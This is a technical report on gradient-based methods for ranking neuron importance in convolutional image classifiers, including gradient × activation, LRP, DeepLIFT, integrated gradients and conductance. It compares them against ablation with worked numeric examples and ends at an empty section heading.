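# Gradient-based rankings of neuron importance in convolutional image classifiers: how good they are and how to compare them fairly

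## Neurons, importance scores and ablation

A convolutional neural network is a program, fitted to data, that researchers use mainly to classify images. Given a photograph, it produces a number for each of a fixed list of classes, such as *bee* or *bedroom*. It computes these numbers through many layers containing thousands of internal parts. A gradient-based attribution method gives each part a score for its contribution to the result. The scores take little computation, but they may not identify the parts that matter. Researchers usually test them by switching parts off and checking whether switching off the high-scoring ones does the most damage.

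### Inside a convolutional layer

A convolutional layer takes in a stack of number grids. For the first layer the stack is the image itself, with one grid each for red, green and blue. The layer holds a set of small arrays of weights, called kernels or filters. Each kernel slides across the stack. At every position the layer multiplies the numbers under the kernel by the kernel's weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The sums for all positions form a new grid. Most of these networks then apply ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. For kernel *k*, with weights *w*ₖ, bias *b*ₖ and input stack *x*, the output grid is

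*z*ₖ = ReLU(*w*ₖ ∗ *x* + *b*ₖ)

where ∗ stands for the sliding multiplication. The grid *z*ₖ is an activation map (or feature map), each number in it is an activation, and the map together with its kernel makes up one channel.

The word "neuron" has two meanings in this literature. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a layer's output as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel, and calls a single cell a neuron. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for a whole feature map, or for one unit of a fully connected layer, which has no positions. This report uses the wider meaning because all the cells of a channel share one kernel. If that kernel responds to floppy ears, dogs on the left and right of the picture will activate different cells of the same channel, so measuring whether the ear detector mattered requires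 looking at the whole channel.

When a channel's contributions are summed into one value, large positive and negative contributions can cancel, leaving a sum near zero. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, computed contributions at every position in ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image classifier, and summed them to get one value per channel. When they separated positive from negative contributions before summing, they found that early-layer channels with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones as well.

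The network's last layer produces one number per class, called the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The target is the quantity whose causes someone wants to trace, and a class logit is a common choice. One advantage of a class's logit over its probability is that it doesn't depend on the other classes' logits, whereas the probability of *bedroom* can fall merely because the logit for *hotel room* went up.

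A gradient is a rate of change. If the gradient of the *bedroom* logit with respect to some activation is 0.3, raising that activation by 0.1 raises the logit by about 0.03. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the target with respect to every activation in one backward pass through the network, so gradient-based scores take little compute. However, a gradient describes the effect of only very small changes, and removing a neuron is usually not a small change.

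### Pixels and neurons

Much of the work on attribution concerns the input. Pixel attribution gives every pixel a score, and researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap laid over the image, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The heatmap shows which parts of the image mattered, but it may highlight a dog's head without showing whether the network relied on a channel for ears, fur or snouts. Neuron attribution scores how much each internal channel mattered.

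It also makes practical sense to rank neurons for a whole class, such as *sports car*, but little sense to rank pixels for one. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) tested both kinds of ranking on VGG16, an older image classifier. They switched off either pixels or units of the first fully connected layer, the most influential first, and recorded how fast the network's output for the predicted class fell. They computed the ordering either for each image separately or as an average over all images of the class. The averaged ordering worked almost as well as the individual one for internal units but not for pixels, as expected, since a car does not occupy the same pixels in every photograph. The test covered only five classes, but this reason applies generally.

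Ranking neurons by activation avoids computing gradients, but it is a poor way to measure importance. As Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) point out in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, an activation is never negative after ReLU, so it doesn't show whether the neuron pushes a logit up or down. A neuron may also be very active and feed into nothing that affects the target. Leino and colleagues compared the two kinds of ranking by keeping only a selection of the units in that fully connected layer of VGG16 and using what remained as a detector for a single class. The intact network recognised 14% of chainsaw images, compared with 21% for the best selection by average activation and 71% for the best selection by a gradient-based score. When they kept only about 1% of the units, selection by activation recognised no images in any case they tried.

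### What fixes the meaning of "important"

Defining an importance score requires choosing the target, the images to average over, and the value that counts as "absent" for a neuron. Papers differ on all three, and some apparent disagreements between them result only from these differences.

The choice of target can change which channels rank highest, even for a single photograph. Leino and colleagues scored the channels of one VGG16 layer on a picture of a sports car. The top two channels responded to a wheel and the side of the car when the target was the network's output for *sports car*. When the target was the difference between the outputs for *sports car* and *convertible*, the most influential channel responded to the hard top. Both rankings are right because they measure influence on different quantities. Melander and colleagues used the highest logit for each image, but their code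 also offers the sum of the several highest logits and the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the prediction is.

The choice of images affects a channel's measured importance at least as much. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed one channel that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Accuracy over all classes fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on images of youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. The channel therefore looks negligible when accuracy is averaged over the whole dataset, although it would rank among the most important in the layer for recognizing bedrooms.

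That difference explains why two papers seem to reach opposite conclusions about channels that respond mainly to one class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured the damage from removing a channel over all classes together. They reported that these channels are no more important than others, and somewhat less important in networks trained on CIFAR-10 (a set of small images in ten classes). Zhou and colleagues confirmed this for overall accuracy. But they also measured the drop in accuracy for the class that each channel's removal hurt most, and that drop was larger for channels that followed one class more closely.

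Measuring a neuron's contribution requires an absent value, an activation to compare against, and the usual one is zero. Zero is a natural choice after ReLU, where it means that the kernel found no match, but other values are possible. Morcos and colleagues tried fixing each neuron at its average activation over the dataset, but kept to zero because the average damaged accuracy more. A zero in the activation map also does not mean that something is missing from the photograph. *What is Missing?* (2026) reports that most channels encode the absence of some concept, including 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, so a channel may well be active because something is missing.

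The target can also be the activation of a neuron in a later layer, in which case the scores show how the network builds one internal detector out of others. Cao and colleagues start from a class logit, find the most important neurons in the layer below, take each of those as a new target, and work downwards until they have a tree. When the target is a neuron, they replace the photographs of the class with the 50 image patches that activate that neuron most strongly.

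A neuron's importance to a later neuron can differ from its importance to the class. For example, a channel that detects curved edges may be vital to a later channel that detects wheels, while the wheel channel contributes little to the logit of the class under study. Or the edge channel may feed two later neurons, one of which raises the logit while the other lowers it by the same amount. A ranking that is good for one kind of importance therefore can't be assumed to be good for the other.

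### Ablation, and why it is too slow

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with a fixed or sampled value, often zero, and rerunning the rest of the network. The resulting change in the target is the neuron's ablation effect, and sorting neurons by this effect gives an ablation ranking.

Researchers judge importance scores against this ranking mostly because they have nothing better. In their review, Wang and colleagues note that importance has no rigorous mathematical definition and that no ground truth exists to check a score against. Researchers rely instead on the causal intuition that removing something important should change the output a lot. But Wang and colleagues also point out that removal may put the network into a state that never occurred in training, which makes it hard to tell how much of the damage comes from losing the feature and how much from the unfamiliar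 state. An ablation ranking is therefore itself a measurement with some error.

Even if ablation is the standard for judging importance, scores are useful because they take less computation. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, wanted to delete the least important channels of a network to make it faster. They call ablating each channel in turn the "oracle", the best criterion for their step-by-step procedure, but say it takes too much computation to be practical. VGG-16 has 4,224 channels in its convolutional layers, and they retrained it on nearly 6,000 bird photographs, so one full round of ablations means running images through the network about 25 million times. The round has to be repeated after each deletion. They did compute the oracle for a single step, as a reference for criteria that take less computation.

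The same calculation gives smaller numbers for an interpretability tool. One photograph and one layer of 2,048 channels require 2,048 partial runs, which is manageable. But a tool that builds a tree as Cao and colleagues do must repeat the runs for every target neuron, using that neuron's own 50 patches. For a layer of that size, this comes to about 100,000 image runs per target. Searching for the best group of channels is impractical, since there are more than 10³⁹ ways to choose 16 channels out of 2,048. Cao and colleagues call the exhaustive search infeasible and select neurons by a gradient-based score instead.

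### Order before scale

People can look at only a few neurons. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* warns that even the hundreds of channels in one layer can overwhelm a user, and that going through the long tail of channels with slight effects would take hours. Doing so may not be worthwhile, since Dhamdhere and colleagues found that 5 to 10 filters out of 5,484 accounted for the classification of a given image. Tools therefore limit the number of neurons, and Cao and colleagues keep 16 per target by default.

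For a cut of that kind only the order counts. Multiply every score by ten and the same 16 neurons stay on the list. A method whose scores come out twice as large as the true ablation effects does no harm, while a method with beautifully calibrated numbers that puts the seventeenth neuron in third place does. (For pruning the concern runs the other way, as mistakes at the bottom of the list are the expensive ones.)

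The scale of the scores still matters in some uses. *What is Missing?* counts a channel as important for a class if it holds at least 5% of the class's total attribution, and this cut-off depends on the sizes of the scores. Scale also matters when comparing neurons across layers. Molchanov and colleagues found that the raw values of some criteria vary in scale with depth, so they rescaled the values layer by layer before merging the layers' lists.

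### Five channels, two orderings

Suppose a layer has five channels, A to E, and the target is the *bedroom* logit for one photograph. With all channels intact, the logit is 9.0 (the numbers in this example are invented). An attribution method gives each channel a score. We then set each channel to zero in turn and record the new logit.

| Neuron | Importance score | Logit after ablation | Ablation effect (fall in logit) |
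|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| B | 2.0 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 8.7 | 0.3 |
| D | −1.2 | 9.9 | −0.9 |
| E | 0.1 | 8.4 | 0.6 |

Channel D lowers the logit, so removing it makes *bedroom* more likely. Ranked by absolute value, the channels are in the order A, B, D, C, E by score and B, A, D, E, C by ablation effect. None of the scores equals its ablation effect, but a tool that shows the top two or top three channels still shows the right ones. A tool that shows only the top channel picks A instead of B, and one that shows the top four includes C instead of E.

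If we rank by signed value instead, with the strongest positive effect first, the scores give A, B, C, E, D and the ablations give B, A, E, C, D. The top three no longer match, although the numbers in the table are the same. Both conventions are in use. Cao and colleagues rank by absolute score, while *What is Missing?* discards negative attributions because that analysis concerns channels whose presence supports the class.

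The value used to represent an absent channel can also distort the comparison. Suppose channel B has nearly the same activation on every photograph. Setting it to its average then changes almost nothing, and its ablation effect drops from 2.4 to perhaps 0.1. If the other four effects stay roughly the same, B falls from first to last in the ablation ranking. A score that measures contributions from zero would still rank B second, and would look poor only because the ablation measured B's contribution relative to its average.

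## How gradient-based methods score a neuron

Ablating a neuron shows how much the target changes when the neuron's activation goes from its actual value to zero. A gradient gives the slope of the target at only one activation value. The methods below all use slopes to estimate the change from ablation, and many of their failures arise because the slope varies between the actual activation and zero.

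Let *H* be the part of the network that turns an image *x* into the scored layer's activations *z*, and *G* the part that turns those activations into the target, so that the whole network computes *F*(*x*) = *G*(*H*(*x*)). If the target is a later neuron, *G* stops at that neuron. In the first formulas, a neuron's activation is a single number *z*, as in a fully connected layer, and *g* is the gradient ∂*G*/∂*z*. An ablation effect is positive when the ablation lowers the target.

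### The gradient, with and without the activation

The simplest score is *g* itself. When applied to pixels, this method is called saliency. In the original version, as Wang and colleagues describe it, a pixel's score is the largest absolute gradient among its three colour values. The gradient ignores how active the neuron is. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with two investments, of *x*₁ and *x*₂ dollars, that will together be worth 1.05*x*₁ + 10*x*₂ in ten years. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar should go into the second. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, they contribute $105,000 and $10,000, so the first contributes more. In the extreme case, a neuron with an activation of zero can have the largest gradient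 in the layer, even though setting it to zero changes nothing. Taking absolute values also hides whether a neuron raises or lowers the target.

Multiplying the gradient by the activation fixes both problems. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point, shows what the product estimates. Hold all other neurons fixed and write *G*(*z*) for the target as a function of this one neuron. Then

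*G*(0) = *G*(*z*) − *g*·*z* + ½·*G*″(ξ)·*z*²

where *G*″ is the second derivative and ξ lies somewhere between 0 and *z*. The effect of zero ablation is therefore

*G*(*z*) − *G*(0) = *g*·*z* − ½·*G*″(ξ)·*z*²

and dropping the last term leaves gradient × activation, *g*·*z*. Molchanov and colleagues derived their 2016 pruning score this way, with the loss as the target. They dropped the second-order term mainly because it takes a lot of computation, and partly because ReLU tends to keep it small.

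Convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling (which keeps the largest activation in each small window) make a class logit a piecewise linear function of the activations. As one neuron shrinks towards zero, the logit changes linearly until a later ReLU switches on or off, or a pooling window picks a different cell. If neither happens before the neuron reaches zero, gradient × activation equals the ablation effect exactly, so all of its error comes from these switches.

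The same score has a second derivation, which works for a whole channel at once. Place a multiplier *m*, called a gate, after channel *k*, so that every activation *z*ₖₚ in the channel (*p* stands for the position) becomes *m*·*z*ₖₚ. A gate of 1 leaves the network as it was, and a gate of 0 ablates the channel. When *m* changes, the activation at position *p* changes at the rate *z*ₖₚ, so the chain rule gives

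∂*G*/∂*m* at *m* = 1 is Σₚ *g*ₖₚ·*z*ₖₚ

which is gradient × activation, summed over positions. The score is thus the slope at the open end of the gate, and it predicts the effect of closing the gate on the assumption that the slope stays the same.

Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, use gates of this kind and credit the idea to a 1988 paper by Mozer. They also show that the gate's gradient equals the sum of weight × gradient over the kernel's weights and bias. This holds because multiplying all these parameters by *m* multiplies the channel's output by *m*, with or without a ReLU. A program can therefore compute the score from parameter gradients without storing feature maps.

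### Saturation and overshoot

Suppose the target is min(*y*, 1), where *y* is the neuron's activation, and *y* = 2. The target has reached its ceiling, so the gradient is 0 and gradient × activation is 0. But setting *y* to zero lowers the target from 1 to 0. This is saturation: the target depends on the neuron and no longer responds to small changes in it. The opposite error occurs for max(*y* − 1, 0) at *y* = 1.1. The gradient is 1 and the score is 1.1, although ablation lowers the target only from 0.1 to 0. (Both functions are variants of examples by Dhamdhere and colleagues, whose printed versions do not produce the values stated for them.)

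Using a class's probability as the target adds another source of saturation. The slope of the probability *p* with respect to that class's logit is *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.001 when *p* is 0.999. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, therefore use the logit. They also subtract the neuron's mean contribution across all classes, because a neuron that raises all logits equally would otherwise get a high score without changing any probability.

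If the target is a later neuron's activation after its ReLU, and that neuron is inactive on an image, its gradient with respect to everything before it is zero. Every score built on the gradient at that image is then zero too, even though ablating a neuron that suppresses the target could switch it on. Using the target neuron's value before the ReLU avoids this. If the target is a later channel, its values at many positions must be combined into one number, such as their sum or maximum.

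### Methods that change the backward pass

At a ReLU, ordinary backpropagation passes the signal from the target back where the ReLU's input was positive and blocks it elsewhere. Guided backpropagation also blocks every negative signal, so its result is no longer the gradient of the target. Suppose a neuron *y* feeds a later neuron *h* = ReLU(3*y*), and the logit contains the term −2*h*. At *y* = 1 the gradient is −6, and ablating *y* would raise the logit by 6. Guided backpropagation blocks the −2 at *h* and gives *y* a score of 0. Wang and colleagues call this inability to detect negative influence a clear drawback. Guided backpropagation can also overstate a neuron's influence. If *y* raises the logit by 5 through one later ReLU and lowers it by 5 through another, the gradient is 0 but the guided score is 5. Like the plain gradient, guided backpropagation does not multiply by the activation.

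Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the value of the target and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, so that each neuron receives a share called its relevance. There are several rules for the split. Under the ε-rule, neuron *i* receives from the neurons *j* of the next layer

*r*ᵢ = Σⱼ *r*ⱼ · *w*ⱼᵢ*z*ᵢ / (Σᵢ′ *w*ⱼᵢ′*z*ᵢ′ + *b*ⱼ ± ε)

where *w*ⱼᵢ is the weight from *i* to *j*, *b*ⱼ is the bias, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a later neuron has relevance 10 and no bias, and two neurons feed it 3 and 2, they receive 6 and 4.

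Ancona and colleagues prove that ε-LRP equals gradient × activation if the network's only nonlinearities are ReLUs, ε is small enough to neglect, and the bias is included in the denominator, so it can absorb part of the relevance. Their proof works backwards one layer at a time, so the result holds for hidden neurons as well as pixels. It covers fully connected, convolutional and pooling layers but not units that multiply activations together. They write LRP as an ordinary backward pass in which the ratio of output to input replaces the slope at each nonlinearity. For a ReLU, the ratio is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, the same as the slope. For a sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in older networks, the ratio at an input of 0.01 is about 50, whereas the slope is 0.25. So in a ReLU classifier, ε-LRP saturates and overshoots just as gradient × activation does. A test that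 lists the two as separate methods should give the same ranking for both. If it doesn't, either the researchers used a different LRP rule or one of the conditions failed.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies RelP, a recent relative of LRP, to language models. RelP freezes each nonlinearity at its effect on the given input, takes the gradient through the simplified network and multiplies it by the activation. Language models contain products of activations, and gradient × activation double-counts them. If *h* = *u*·*v*, and both *u* and *v* are proportional to *z*, then *z*·∂*h*/∂*z* = 2*h*. RelP therefore halves the gradient at every such product. In a ReLU network without products, neither change affects the result, so RelP is the same as gradient × activation.

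DeepLIFT needs an additional forward pass on a reference image, often a black one, to record the reference activation of every unit. Its Rescale rule then replaces the slope at each nonlinearity *f* by the average slope between the two runs,

(*f*(*v*) − *f*(*v*′)) / (*v* − *v*′)

where *v* is the nonlinearity's input on the photograph and *v*′ its input on the reference image. If a ReLU's input goes from −2 to 2, its output goes from 0 to 2, and the average slope is 0.5 even though the slope at the photograph is 1. DeepLIFT chains these averages backwards in the usual way and multiplies the result by the neuron's change from its reference activation. On the two functions above it gives 1 and 0.1, the same as ablation.

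However, the chain rule holds for slopes at a point but not in general for average slopes, so DeepLIFT's scores depend on how the network breaks a function into steps. As Shrikumar and colleagues note, two networks that compute the same function may get slightly different scores. Scores that avoid this are called implementation invariant. Products cause a larger failure. For example, when the inputs to ReLU(*x*₁ − 1)·ReLU(*x*₂), a function that Ancona and colleagues use, go from a reference of zero to *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1, the output rises by 1 but the Rescale scores add up to 2. The rule used in a test also matters. Version 0.6.6 of the DeepLIFT software applies Rescale only to convolutional layers. For fully connected layers, it defaults to RevealCancel, a more complicated rule meant for some cases in which both Rescale and integrated gradients fail.

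### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) averages the slope over many points. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed it for pixels in 2017. With a reference image *x*′, the score of pixel *i* is

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the image moves in a straight line from the reference to the photograph. The integral averages the gradient along this line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. To score neurons, one can treat the hidden layer as if it were the input and do the same with *G*:

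IGₖ = (*z*ₖ − *z*′ₖ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*G*(*z*′ + α(*z* − *z*′))/∂*z*ₖ dα

In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at a finite number of points. For min(*y*, 1) at *y* = 2, with zero as the reference and five steps, the gradients at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, and multiplying by 2 gives 0.8, while the exact integral is 1. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) reports that the method's originators recommend between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

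IG satisfies completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the target on the photograph and the target at the reference. At each point on the path, the sum over neurons of gradient times rate of change is the rate at which the target changes, and adding up that rate along the path gives the total difference. Gradient × activation does not satisfy completeness in general, as the two functions above show. But completeness is a weak guarantee for a ranking. It constrains only the sum of the scores, so a method that gave the entire difference to one randomly chosen neuron would also satisfy it.

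Other axioms narrow the choice less than people once thought. The IG paper claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along some path, satisfy completeness together with a few other conditions. Lundstrom and colleagues show that this is false as stated, because the claim relied on a cost-sharing theorem in which more demand never lowers the total cost, whereas a logit can rise or fall as an input increases. They restore a version of the result by adding an axiom that no score may be negative if moving any input towards its actual value never lowers the output. Many paths still satisfy all of these axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that dependence on the path is not necessarily an error, because attribution has no unique answer without further assumptions.

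IG and gradient × activation disagree on both of the earlier functions because of the constant 1, which acts as a bias. If the layers after the scored one had no biases, halving all of the scored layer's activations would halve the logit without switching any ReLU on or off. The gradient would therefore stay the same all the way to zero, and the two scores would be equal. Trained networks generally have biases, so the scores differ by an amount that depends on the network.

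### One neuron at a time or all together

The two functions also make IG look better than it is, because each has only one neuron. IG then averages the gradient between zero and that neuron's actual activation, so its score has to equal the ablation effect. In a layer of many neurons, IG scales all of them down together, whereas an ablation ranking usually removes one and leaves the others intact. Ancona and colleagues show that the effect of zeroing one feature also equals its activation times an average gradient, but the average is taken as only that feature moves between zero and its actual value. Gradient × activation uses the gradient before any neuron is changed, while IG uses gradients from states in which the other neurons are scaled down too.

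Two small cases show the difference. In both, *y*₁ = *y*₂ = 1 and the reference is zero.

| Target | Effect of ablating either neuron | Effect of ablating both | Gradient × activation, each | IG, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(*y*₁ + *y*₂, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| max(*y*₁ + *y*₂ − 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first row either neuron is enough, and in the second the target needs both. Gradient × activation gives the correct effect of removing one neuron in both rows, and IG gives the correct total for removing the pair. Dhamdhere and colleagues remark that ablating filters one at a time artificially favours gradient × activation. Their complaint is fair if the aim is to measure what several neurons do together, but the gradient with all other neurons intact is better suited to predicting single ablations. Ancona and colleagues prove that one number per feature cannot add up to the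 correct effect for subsets of every size unless the network behaves linearly, so no list of scores can serve every purpose.

### Conductance and the path through the image

IG for a hidden layer need not move along a straight line between activations. One can instead fade in the image from the reference and let the hidden layer follow. Leino and colleagues proposed a score of this kind, internal influence, which is the average gradient along the image path:

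∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*y* dα

Internal influence does not multiply the gradient by the neuron's change. For min(*y*, 1) at *y* = 2, it gives 0.5 if *y* rises steadily from 0, because the gradient is 1 for only half of the path. Internal influence can also have the wrong sign. In an example from Dhamdhere and colleagues, the neuron is *y* = −*x* and the target is *y*. Going from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1 lowers the target by 1, but internal influence is +1. The same error occurs after ReLU, where activations are never negative, for any neuron that is less active on the photograph than on the reference image.

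Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed conductance to fix this. They start from the IG score of each pixel, keep only the part of its gradient that passes through neuron *y*, and sum over the pixels:

Cond = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*F*/∂*y* · ∂*y*/∂*x*ᵢ dα

In this form, the score needs the derivative of every neuron with respect to every pixel. The original implementation scaled so badly that one of its tests was limited to 100 images. Shrikumar and colleagues then proved that the formula can be simplified to remove the pixel terms.

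Write γᵢ(α) = *x*′ᵢ + α(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) for the value of pixel *i* along the path. The path is straight, so *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ equals dγᵢ/dα at every α, and this factor can move inside the integral:

Cond = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂*F*/∂*y* · ∂*y*/∂γᵢ · dγᵢ/dα dα

The term ∂*F*/∂*y* is the same for all pixels. Swapping the sum and the integral gives

Cond = ∫₀¹ ∂*F*/∂*y* · ( Σᵢ ∂*y*/∂γᵢ · dγᵢ/dα ) dα

By the chain rule, the expression in brackets is the rate at which the neuron's activation changes along the path:

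Cond = ∫₀¹ ∂*F*/∂*y* · d*y*/dα dα

This is path IG on the hidden layer, along whatever curve the activations trace while the image fades in. With *n* steps and images *x*⁽ˢ⁾ = *x*′ + (*s*/*n*)(*x* − *x*′), the integral becomes the Riemann sum

Cond ≈ Σₛ₌₁ⁿ ∂*F*(*x*⁽ˢ⁾)/∂*y* · [*y*(*x*⁽ˢ⁾) − *y*(*x*⁽ˢ⁻¹⁾)]

Each step takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which together give the terms for every neuron in the layer. Shrikumar and colleagues call this way of computing conductance Neuron Integrated Gradients. With a single step, the formula reduces to the gradient times the change from the reference activation. Conductance is also complete, meaning that the scores in any one layer add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′).

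Before the simplification, conductance can be laid out as a table with a row for each pixel and a column for each neuron. Summing a row gives the pixel's IG score, and summing a column gives the neuron's conductance. Lundstrom and colleagues sum each column over only the pixels in one region, which shows which neurons are responsible for the attribution to, say, a single traffic light. Melander and colleagues use a related method that takes gradients only at the photograph itself. They multiply the gradient of the output with respect to a channel by the gradient of that channel with respect to each pixel. The result maps which pixels the output is sensitive to through the chosen channels.

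The curve affects the ranking because a neuron gets no credit if its activation changes only where the output stays flat. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026), a paper on text-ranking models, gives this explanation. Suppose the image is a single brightness *x* that goes from 0 to 2, the two neurons are *y*₁ = *x* and *y*₂ = 3·ReLU(*x* − 1), and the target is min(*y*₁ + *y*₂, 1). *y*₁ ends at 2 and *y*₂ at 3, but *y*₂ gets no credit because it changes only after *x* passes 1, when the target is already flat.

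| Score | *y*₁ | *y*₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance (image path) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| IG on a straight path between activations | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Total change × average gradient on the image path | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Along the image path, *y*₁ raises the target to its ceiling before *y*₂ becomes active, so conductance gives *y*₁ all the credit. Along the straight path, both neurons rise together, and the larger one, *y*₂, gets more credit. Both paths give complete scores, but they rank the neurons in opposite orders. Ablating either neuron alone has no effect on the target, because the other is enough to reach the ceiling.

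Conductance can also give a nonzero score to a neuron that is inactive on the photograph. Suppose the neuron's activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 2, and falls back to 0 in the second half, where the gradient is 0.5. Its conductance is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, although setting the neuron to zero changes nothing. IG on the straight path gives it 0, because the factor *z* − *z*′ is 0. A straight path that starts from zero activations is therefore safer for predicting the effect of zero ablation.

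The third row of the table shows what Arora and colleagues call IG-inputs, which they trace to Hanna and colleagues (2024). It averages the gradient along the image path and then multiplies by the neuron's total change. Arora and colleagues describe its path integral as misspecified because it does not account for when the neuron changed. The result is close to conductance if the neuron changes at a steady rate. It is not close in the example, where *y*₂ gets the highest score for a change that came after the target had stopped changing.

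Arora and colleagues trace another variant, IG-activations, to Marks and colleagues (2025). This variant interpolates the activation and keeps the input fixed. The formula Arora and colleagues give moves only the scored neuron. Taken literally, this integral is the exact ablation effect and needs a separate series of passes for every neuron. Scoring a whole layer at once requires moving all its neurons together, which gives IG on the straight path. (The appendix omits the factor 1/*n* from the sums for both variants, which multiplies all scores by the same number and does not affect the ranking.) They consider conductance arguably the most principled of the three and note that recent benchmarks of language-model attribution do not use it.

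Vision researchers can compute conductance with Captum, a library of attribution methods whose *Layer Attribution* page describes a conductance function based on both 2018 papers. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026) uses Captum to score whole blocks of a network. A paper that reports "IG" for neurons should state the path, because method names don't reliably identify the formula. Captum's *API Reference* lists conductance, internal influence and layer integrated gradients as separate functions, and puts "Neuron Integrated Gradients" in another group.

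### Noise and random references

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input several times and averages the resulting scores. These scores may be plain gradients or IG, and the average includes the activation as a factor only if the scores themselves do. Averaging helps where the gradient changes sharply between nearby points, but it does little against saturation. For example, adding noise of about 0.2 to *y* = 2 leaves the gradient of min(*y*, 1) at zero. Noise large enough to bring *y* below 1 would produce inputs unlike any photograph.

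Gradient SHAP averages IG over a set of reference images. For each sample, it draws a random reference, picks a random point on the line from that reference to the photograph, and multiplies the gradient there by the change from the reference to the photograph. Lundstrom and colleagues show that completeness holds for the exact average, so the scores add up to the target on the photograph minus the mean target over the references. With a finite sample, this holds only approximately. For min(*y*, 1) at *y* = 2, references of 0 and 2 in equal numbers give scores of 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Because the method measures how the photograph differs from the references, a neuron with the same activation on the photograph and every reference scores zero, however large its effect under zero ablation. Cao and colleagues treat SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP as follow-ups to IG and compare both with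 IG as neuron scores.

The next table shows the results of applying the methods to the first two functions. Zero is the only reference, *y* rises steadily from it, and SmoothGrad uses small noise.

| Method | Multiplies the gradient by | min(*y*, 1) at *y* = 2 | max(*y* − 1, 0) at *y* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | nothing | 0 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad on plain gradients | nothing | 0 | about 1 |
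| Internal influence | nothing | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Gradient × activation, ε-LRP | activation | 0 | 1.1 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | change from reference | 1 | 0.1 |
| IG, conductance | change from reference | 1 | 0.1 |
| Gradient SHAP (average over many samples) | change from reference | 1 | 0.1 |
| Zero ablation | | 1 | 0.1 |

### From positions to a channel

In a convolutional layer, all these methods produce a number for every position in every channel. Captum returns conductance in the shape of the layer's output, and the user has to turn each channel's grid of numbers into one score.

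Suppose a channel has two active positions whose gradient × activation is +3 and −2.9. Their sum is 0.1, and the sum of their absolute values is 5.9. Ablating the channel sets both positions to zero at once, and the first-order estimate of that is the plain sum:

*G*(*z*) − *G*(channel *k* at zero) ≈ Σₚ *g*ₖₚ·*z*ₖₚ = 3 − 2.9 = 0.1

This is the gate's gradient again, since one gate scales all positions together. The figure of 5.9 measures how much the positions push the target in either direction, but it does not estimate the effect of removing the channel. A second channel with +1 at two positions would have a sum of 2 under both rules. It would rank above the first channel by plain sum and far below it by absolute values, and only the plain-sum ranking agrees with the expected ablation effects. The order of summing and squaring matters too. For the first channel, the square of the sum is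 0.01, and the sum of the squares is 17.41.

The activation and gradient have to be multiplied at each position before summing over positions. Suppose a channel has two positions, one with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0, and the other with an activation of 0 and a gradient of 5. Both products are 0, so the channel contributes nothing to first order. Multiplying the average activation by the average gradient would give 5 × 2.5 = 12.5.

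Dividing a neuron's summed score by the number of positions in its map, as Molchanov and colleagues did in 2016, can change the order only in a ranking that mixes layers. A 56 by 56 map has 64 times as many positions as a 7 by 7 map, so averaging divides the earlier layer's scores by a number 64 times larger. The effect of ablating a neuron isn't divided this way, so the sum is the right choice for comparing neurons across layers by effect.

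### From one image to many

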